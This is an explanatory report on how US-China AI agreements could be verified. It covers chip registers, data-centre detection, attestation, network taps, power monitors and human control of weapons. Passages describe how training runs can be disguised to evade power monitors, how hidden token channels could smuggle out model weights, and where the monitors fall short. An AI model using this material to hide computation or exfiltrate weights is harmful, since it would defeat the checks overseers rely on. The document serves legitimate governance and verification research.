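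In both cases people knew where to look. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations are unknown, or to tracking what happens inside one once it is built. Its study focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the number of chips at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which Huawei had publicised. They excluded a zone with few cooling towers, because AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones. They then counted and measured the cooling units on the four remaining buildings and calculated that these could remove enough heat for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. The site's power equipment provides a cross-check, since the substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, according to Xataka's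 *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed four months between sale and installation. They concluded that three of the buildings were running, with about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s in computing power. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

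The estimate for the present day has a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is precise enough to compare two countries' industries, but an inspector could not use it to tell whether 20,000 chips had gone missing.

Small sites are also hard to find by their electricity use. A data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that around 500 data centres worldwide have capacity above 10 megawatts, and a state could put the chips in one of those. Intelligence agencies have better tools than commercial satellites, including informants and intercepted messages, but these have limits too. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that finding one with 10,000 is probably feasible. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding a site with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

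### Inspecting declared and suspected sites

Inspections of declared sites need no new technology. A government hands over a list of serial numbers, and inspectors choose some at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 60 serial numbers, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that belongs to a missing chip. If only 100 chips are missing, the chance falls to about 45%. Cameras and monitored gates, like the one at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, would make it harder to remove chips between visits.

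The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates, from November 2024, of how long each method would take to prepare, together with its main gap.

| Method | Time needed | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of owners and locations | Under 1 year | Chips that owners never register |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year | Undeclared sites |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Small sites, and whether a building holds AI chips |
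| Monitored gates | Under 2 years | Chips that never entered the site |
| Timed signals to chips | 2 to 4 years | Chips whose keys someone has copied |

Scher and Thiergart are optimistic because physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. People with a list and cameras can do now what secure location hardware might do in several years. But physical access involves the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in older agreements, since an inspector who walks through a rival's data centres learns what the rival owns and where to attack it. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments would accept this, given worldwide political will like that in the United States after 11 September 2001.

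Random checks of listed sites cannot reveal a site that is not on the list. To find an unlisted site, a government would depend on intelligence, whistleblowers, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. It would then need the right to inspect the site.

### A draft agreement based on counting chips

Scher and colleagues combine these methods in a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They acknowledge there is no political will for such a treaty today. The draft is still useful for other purposes because it sets out numbers and deadlines that most proposals leave vague.

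It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would have no oversight. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

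Any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to gather these clusters and submit a register of them, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

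Monitors would also follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point to the workaround already used for nuclear inspections, in which Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

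The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow for a banned run. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

16 chips is far fewer than foreign intelligence can be expected to find. The draft relies on each country's own authorities to track down small clusters, with international inspectors watching. This could work well against a company breaking the law, but it would work badly against a government hiding chips, because that government would be in charge of the search.

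Challenge inspections are supposed to cover that case. The draft gives a council the power to approve them. The council at first consists only of the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. On their own, these provisions would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, so negotiators would need to rule that out explicitly.

### Why a fixed threshold loses its force

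If an agreement instead set its limit at 10^26 operations, a 100-day run at the limit would need about 29,000 H100s. Each chip, working at about 40% of its top speed, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Together the chips would draw about 35 megawatts, and intelligence agencies could probably find them if they were all in one place.

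Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress this way, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The table shows how, at that rate, the number of operations needed for a model that takes 10^26 today would fall.

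| | Operations | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 29,000 | 35 megawatts |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 6 megawatts |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1 megawatt |

If the limit stays at 10^26 operations, a developer can train the same model a year later within the rules, using a sixth of the permitted operations. Governments could respond by lowering the limit each year, but intelligence agencies would learn to find smaller buildings much more slowly than diplomats could revise the limit. The agencies would have to find clusters of 4,800 chips, and later of 800, which is in the range where Scher and colleagues are no longer sure that anyone could.

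The speed of this decline is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart used an older estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, the fall to 800 chips would take a little over three years. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have brought a sevenfold saving by itself, and another jump of that size could come with little warning.

A training limit of 10^26 operations would already have missed many capable models in 2025. Scher and colleagues cite two near the frontier, DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Both figures are a twentieth of the limit or less. Confident estimates of training compute exist for only some models because developers publish so little, and a secret project would publish nothing.

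Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, who can use them to build even more capable models. An agreement that covered only the most advanced models of the day could therefore keep watching the largest clusters. That would not be enough if the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because a model that has reached that level is no less dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere. A large lead in chips also does not guarantee a long lead in models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

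A government that wanted to cheat could also divide the work among several sites. Google has already trained its Gemini models across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run on 100,000 chips split among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a state determined to break the agreement could afford it.

The 16-chip limit in the draft treaty would become less effective in the same way. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a capability that an unmonitored cluster initially needed two years to reach would take four months after one year and about 20 days after two. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well, and to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. The success of their chip count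 would then depend on research restrictions that are much harder to verify.

### How a chip count bears on the four commitments

A chip count would be most useful for biological and cyber commitments that place duties on the developers of frontier models. If the United States and China each promised to make developers test powerful models before release, a register of chips would show which companies and laboratories could train one. If one country found a large cluster missing from the other's register, it could ask about that cluster specifically. The two countries would need other methods to check whether a declared cluster was running a forbidden computation. The count would also do little about models whose weights are already public, since people can run small ones on a laptop.

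Counting chips would do little to verify human control of weapons. The software that picks a target may run on modest hardware inside a drone, and a chip count would not show whether an officer approved the strike. Counting would help slightly with emergency warning, because a list of large data centres and their operators could help officials work out whom to call when an AI system is out of control. But a government could declare every chip it owns and still not report an accident.

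## Can inspectors learn what AI chips are doing without seeing secrets?

Inspectors could count 30,000 AI chips in a data centre and still not know whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a new one. They could not find out just by visiting the building, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, but full access to the computers could expose the host's model weights, its training data and perhaps what its armed forces use AI for.

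Most proposals try to protect secrets by checking one narrow claim at a time. The two sides agree on a program, which runs on the host's private data, and the inspectors see only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit. According to Lawfare, "privacy-preserving" techniques can assure the inspectors that the right program ran on the right data without showing them the data.

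In principle, mathematics alone could provide this assurance. A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show that it carried out a computation correctly while revealing nothing else, and the inspectors don't have to trust the host's machines. But these proofs are very slow to produce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that proving one answer of 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a fairly small model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. Practical schemes therefore rely on some hardware, and rivals have to agree on whose hardware to use.

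### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 paper by researchers mainly from the American research organisation RAND, divides the inspectors' task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the host has described its declared computations truthfully and that the models involved have the properties the agreement requires. They must also confirm that the host ran no undeclared computations, either on known chips or at hidden sites. The paper proposes six layers of evidence.

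| Layer | What it would do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips keep a trustworthy record of their own work | The chip's designer and manufacturer. Insecure chips may need replacing. |
| Network taps | Copy data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips. |
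| Physical sensors | Compare power use with the declared work | Secure sensors, and a separate trusted cluster for re-running work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Expose inconsistencies between accounts | Whether staff can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Find evidence without the host's help | Sources that a third party may be unable to check |

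Each layer, if fully implemented, is supposed to be enough by itself, with the others as backup. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. According to the paper, the three that rely on hardware will probably remain possible to circumvent until research has advanced much further. The layers are also more likely to fail together against a government than against a company, because a government can control the building, the chips and the staff at once.

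### Security features in the chip

Some recent AI chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the loaded software and signs that fingerprint with its private key. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets a remote inspector confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer on a genuine chip, without seeing the model's weights.

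Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but they are not ready for inspections between rivals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the feature needs more research before governments can rely on it. It cites an earlier finding that the protection did not yet cover work spread over several chips, which would exclude any large training run, although Nvidia had suggested adding that coverage. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of inference, which means running a trained model. It estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required attested inference. At the time, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service.

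Attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. China would have to believe that Nvidia and its manufacturer in Taiwan had left no back door, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can repair a malicious circuit once the chip has left the factory.

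### Sealing a record of the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that needs no processor trusted by both sides. Their device would sit on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The procedure would run as follows:

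1. The device overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither can carry a hidden message.
2. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspectors.
3. An optical splitter gives the host an identical copy of what the inspectors receive, so the host can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes.
4. The host stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
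5. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes. The host must send the matching data to a secure cluster, which re-runs the computation and reports whether the results agree.

Each side relies on some components and watches the rest through splitters, which are simple pieces of glass. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the outcome.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller amount for parts.

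The record covers only what enters or leaves the building, so a host could still run a secret computation inside. The device is meant to stop the host from getting the results out, but it would not yet do this well enough. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token a model produces could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The leak would shrink towards zero if inspectors could reproduce the model's output exactly.

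Taps on the links between chips would show more of what happens inside. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems with these taps, including whether the light signal needs amplifying after the tap splits it and whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time.

A cruder device would limit the speed of those links. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a low enough limit blocks training while the chips still serve customers. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference. Amodo, a hardware company, has built a prototype limiter. Inspectors would have to trust the limiter but would learn nothing about the data passing through it. The device would suit only data centres that have agreed to do no training.

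### Re-running the record

The last step of the procedure is harder than it sounds because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Chips round numbers, and the rounding depends on the type of chip and on how many requests it handles at once. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues describe, repeating a request 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

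Their own method requires the host and the inspectors to use the same random numbers. Over 98% of tokens then match exactly, and inspectors can judge whether the remaining differences look like rounding. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the declared model from a compressed version almost perfectly. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because the inspectors' computer can process the finished answer all at once. When the researchers allowed two types of Nvidia chip, small deviations in one of the models became harder to detect. Inspectors of a Chinese data centre would probably need some Huawei chips of their own.

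Repeating a whole training run to check it would be far too expensive. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides training into blocks and records hashes at their boundaries, so that a checker can recompute any one block separately. The method protects customers of a commercial AI service and uses the security features of chips, so rivals who distrust each other's chips could not adopt it as it is.

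### Where to re-run it

The host's records contain its secrets, so the computer that re-runs them must be one that neither side can spy on. Harack and colleagues, in their Oxford-led report of July 2025, propose a mutually verified data centre, possibly on neutral ground, whose hardware and software both sides have checked. Because the most sensitive checking would happen in one place that both sides can guard, ordinary data centres would need only simpler devices with a narrow purpose.

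In their five-year forecast for data-centre rules, Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover even the secret work of armed forces and intelligence agencies. They are less sure that agreements to detect and respond to emergencies inside computers can be verified, and rate this "no" today and "maybe" in five years. They think agreements to pool resources for a common goal can be verified now, because the institutions that manage such projects already show members how their contributions are used.

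The public prototypes are still small. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed of sixteen AI chips, and acknowledges that it is not "treaty-grade" and that nobody has solved how to scale up to 100,000 chips. Lucid has a commercial interest in the technology, which makes its admission of these limits somewhat more credible. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI companies asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

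### How many computations to check

Inspectors do not have to re-run everything. Suppose 1% of the computations in a data centre's log are false, and inspectors re-run 300 chosen at random. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. In general, if a fraction p of the entries is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

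1 − (1 − p)^k

The same 300 checks are enough for a log of 100,000 entries or 100 billion. Detecting a smaller share of false entries takes more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of entries were false.

The chance of finding a forbidden training run depends heavily on what counts as one log entry. If the whole run appeared as a single entry among a million, 300 checks would find it only 0.03% of the time. If the log instead had one entry for each hour of each chip's work, a run that occupied 29,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips for 100 days would fill 29% of the entries for that period, and ten checks would have about a 97% chance of finding it.

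Re-runs can also fail to match by accident. If this happens for one in 1,000 honestly reported computations, inspectors who check 300 have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. An agreement would have to specify how many mismatches justify an accusation.

The formula covers only computations that the host logged, because inspectors draw their sample from the log. All 300 checks could succeed while a third of the chips ran unlogged computations, and checking three million entries would not reveal them. The inspectors need separate evidence that the log accounts for all of the chips' time.

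### Measuring electricity

Power use can provide some of that evidence, because every computation consumes energy. Inspectors can clamp their own sensor around a power cable, and the host cannot change the readings with software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power use while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program that analysed five-second recordings could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

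Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. The program still detected training at least 99% of the time under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected training only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, until they added a rule aimed at that disguise, which raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. The extra rule shows that researchers can respond to a disguise they know about, but inspectors would also face disguises they had never seen.

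*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. It is built from recordings of a chip doing permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test is also weak evidence of the false-alarm rate, because the chip was working for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

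The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the host tampers with it, the monitor may miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know is forbidden. His experiment used one small model on one chip.

Fast sensors could themselves expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements of this kind to recover a model's design and weights, and even users' text. A host might reasonably refuse to let a rival attach such a sensor to its chips.

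A slower meter on the whole building's power supply would reveal less. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, this disguise required between 93% and 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. All the power readings were simulated, so the test still needs to be repeated in a working data centre.

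### Asking the staff

Interviews and whistleblower channels need no new hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one way to verify AI developers' claims, because it would let employees credibly confirm or dispute them. The RAND paper recommends channels that are confidential and limited to violations of the agreement, so they don't become a general route for leaking trade secrets.

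The sampling formula gives a rough idea of the value of insiders' reports. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. This assumes that people decide independently, which they may not if their government picks loyal staff and punishes informers. The United States and China would also get different amounts of information from the same channel if employees in one country felt safer using it. Because a report might be false, it would be best used to direct inspectors to a particular log or building.

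### A joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. It examines how broad goals for governing AI could become concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with authorities and industry. They also call for verification research that both countries can trust. The paper shows that experts from both sides can describe the problem in common terms, but it does not commit either government.

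Checks by people with access to AI developers would have to start from rules that differ between countries. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. China's rules do not give independent evaluators ongoing access while a company develops a model. US regulations do not require such access either, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed it for American laboratories.

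Technical proof also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing weights or data. For the most demanding proofs, this is still possible mainly in principle, because a zero-knowledge proof of a single answer takes so long.

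### A claim that is fairly easy to check

A commentary in War on the Rocks considers a rule under which the United States and China would ban training runs above a threshold unless the country declared them and allowed monitoring. Suppose that, under a similar rule, a host claims that no training run above 10^26 operations took place in a data centre during the past 100 days. A run of that size would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for the whole period. It would affect the building's power use, the traffic between chips and a large share of the log, and many employees would probably know about it.

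The claim is easiest to check at a site that does only inference. A limit on the links between chips would obstruct training, and a power meter would provide a second check. If a disguised training run had a 13% chance of going undetected by the meter each day, its chance of going undetected for three days would be about 0.2%. That calculation optimistically treats the days as independent, but a disguise that works once may keep working. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% a day, the meter would have about a 10% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 days. Inspectors could respond to an alarm by re-running more of that day's log.

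The claim becomes harder to check if the site may also train smaller models, because inspectors must then measure how much computation took place. Power readings measure this poorly because some kinds of arithmetic use much less energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia's older A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what a chip could do at full speed using the declared number format. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could re-run the declared work and the host accepted the strictest further restrictions.

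Even 5.9% is a lot in a large data centre. If the figure also held for H100s, 100,000 of them could perform about 5 × 10^25 hidden operations in 100 days. That is half the limit in this example, and about ten times the number used to train gpt-oss-120B in 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to combine power readings with taps, logs or staff interviews.

If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the host to switch the chips off. Inspectors or approved devices then keep confirming that the chips are off. This is much easier than verifying what running chips are doing, but the host loses the use of its chips.

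### A claim that is hard to check

The host might instead claim that a certain model was not used to plan a cyberattack. Some proposals would require such claims. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, for example, suggests a list of forbidden uses that could include fraud and covert influence campaigns.

Planning an attack may take only a few conversations, which use no more power than any others. Attestation could prove which model answered, and a re-run could prove that the logged answer is genuine. Neither would reveal what the user intended, since a company's own security staff may ask the same questions about a network's weaknesses as an attacker.

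Somebody would therefore have to judge what the conversations mean. A program in a mutually verified data centre could scan them without showing them to the inspectors. But if a service handled a billion conversations a day and the program wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent conversations every day, and people would have to read private text to sort them out. Random checks would not solve this either, because if one of the billion conversations was criminal, checking a million of them would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

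The claim also covers every copy of the model. If the weights are public, or the host keeps a second copy on chips outside the agreement, even a perfect check of one data centre is weak evidence for the claim. If the suspected user is the host's own intelligence agency, its conversations with the model are among the secrets the host most wants to protect.

The host could make a narrower claim, such as that a data centre applied an agreed misuse filter to every customer request last month. Inspectors could check this by sampling sealed records, if they had evidence that the records were complete. Records like those Dong describes could also help after an attack. If investigators know roughly when it happened and what it hit, they could ask the host to search its records for that activity, which is much easier than proving that nobody ever misused the model.

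## Can a promise of human control over weapons be checked?

Human control over weapons is harder to check than a data centre, which stays in one place and draws measurable power. A decision to fire a weapon may take a second, in a command post or aboard a drone, and armed forces let very few outsiders near either. The clearest promise that the United States and China have put in writing concerns nuclear weapons.

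### The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed, in much looser terms, the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear point.

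Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He called it a basic principle to build on and said he did not believe anybody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. When a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a similar text from a conference in Seoul, Sullivan would not explain what had changed. He also said he had no assurances that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

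The Lima promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still shape almost everything that leads up to that decision, from the detection of launches by satellite to the advice a leader hears. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, which had been caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. If software had done Petrov's job and passed the warning on, a human leader would still have decided whether to fire back. A government could therefore keep the Lima promise and still start a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

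Leaders also need to know how far to trust a warning. Suppose a system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, while the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. The system will then raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. A leader who has ten minutes to decide, and hears from an AI adviser only that the system never misses an attack, might well conclude that missiles are coming.

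It is also unclear whether a leader may delegate the decision in advance. By most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. The crew would decide whether to fire, but only after a machine had given them the authority. Biden and Xi did not settle whether this counts as human control.

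The Biden administration had already gone further than the Lima sentence in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to cover early warning and advice. Negotiators could borrow it, but they would have to agree on which information is critical.

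### What could stand in for inspecting nuclear command

To confirm that no computer can launch a missile, inspectors would need to know who can give the order, how it travels, how crews confirm that it is genuine and how long each step takes. An enemy who wanted to cut a leader off from the missiles would need the same information. This is an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

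Even a government willing to take that risk could not prove much. Inspectors would have to rule out a hidden route to launch, and they would learn little about a tenth route from seeing a person on each of the other nine. The host could also change the software after they left.

Published doctrine is one substitute for inspection. A government can easily write it and then ignore it, but armed forces train their crews on it. A secret automatic mode would contradict their training, so some crew members might notice and report it.

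National law can add some outside pressure. In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Congressional committees can question officers about this, partly in public. China's legislature doesn't question its armed forces in public, so Beijing would learn more than Washington from an exchange of laws.

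The two governments could also tell each other about past failures. In 1979 a training exercise was loaded by mistake into American warning computers and looked like a mass Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. Officers caught the errors in time. Each government could describe an old failure, and who had the authority to override the machine, without exposing its current system. This would be only a confidence-building measure, since each side would choose which failures to admit.

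Checks on human control over weapons could be discussed in the new dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI.

### How to read the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi also met separately that day. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, in his CNBC interview the next day, described their understanding on military AI in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

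These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision that involves AI. The second covers only major actions, but seems to apply for as long as they last. The third covers the launch of a major operation, so one order at the start might satisfy it. As VOA noted, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so no text shows which rule the presidents meant.

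Judging by the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China has publicly urged a general principle of human control over AI but has not confirmed a rule about weapons. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. It reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but presents the sentence on AI as Xi's own view.

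The word "major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths, the rank of the officer in charge or the risk of a wider war. A strike by 200 drones on a naval base would probably be major by all of these measures, while a single drone that killed two soldiers in a lorry might not qualify by any of them. If small attacks are exempt, a country could carry out 200 of them on different days, each without human approval, and claim that none was major.

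"Involved" is just as flexible. The table takes the strike on the naval base and shows what a person might do in it.

| The person's part | What the machine decides | Would it count as "involved"? |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and approves each of 200 targets | How to reach them | Yes, on almost any reading |
| Approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes | Which targets to propose | Formally yes, with three seconds for each target |
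| Orders the attack on the base | Which ships and buildings to hit | Yes, if a single order at the start is enough |
| Watches and can call the drones back | Everything, unless the person steps in | Disputed |
| Wrote the rules of engagement months earlier | Everything on the day | Only on the loosest reading |

The second row may be the most realistic. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Without any new technology, negotiators could write scenarios like those in the table into an agreement and specify which ones would violate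 it.

### American and Chinese rules on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons raise the same question at a much lower level of command. A soldier who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Many armed drones are not autonomous, because an operator makes every decision to attack. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, and these would fall outside the understanding that Bessent described.

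US policy, set out in Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (last updated in January 2023), requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment when they decide to send the weapon into a particular area against a particular kind of target. They don't have to approve each attack, although people often think the directive requires this. American officials have told other governments that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation.

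The directive's firmest requirement is that senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement in the use of military AI, but Congress has not passed them, according to Frudd. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has meanwhile announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

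China has proposed a ban on some autonomous weapons, but only those that fit a narrow description. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks, it listed five traits of an "unacceptable" weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

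Most readers take the list to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Few armies would want such a weapon, since it would endanger their own soldiers. Under this reading, a drone that picks its own targets but has a working stop button would be acceptable.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, shows how little the two rules exclude. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into the source without a person approving the target. The American definition makes it an autonomous weapon, which the United States could build after a review. It attacks only radars and does not learn, so it lacks at least two of the traits on the Chinese list. Both countries could field thousands of such drones without breaking their own rules.

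An outsider would also struggle to check either rule. The American reviews are secret, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a judgement was appropriate. An outsider could ask China to demonstrate the stop button, but a demonstration would not prove that the button works in war or that anyone would press it.

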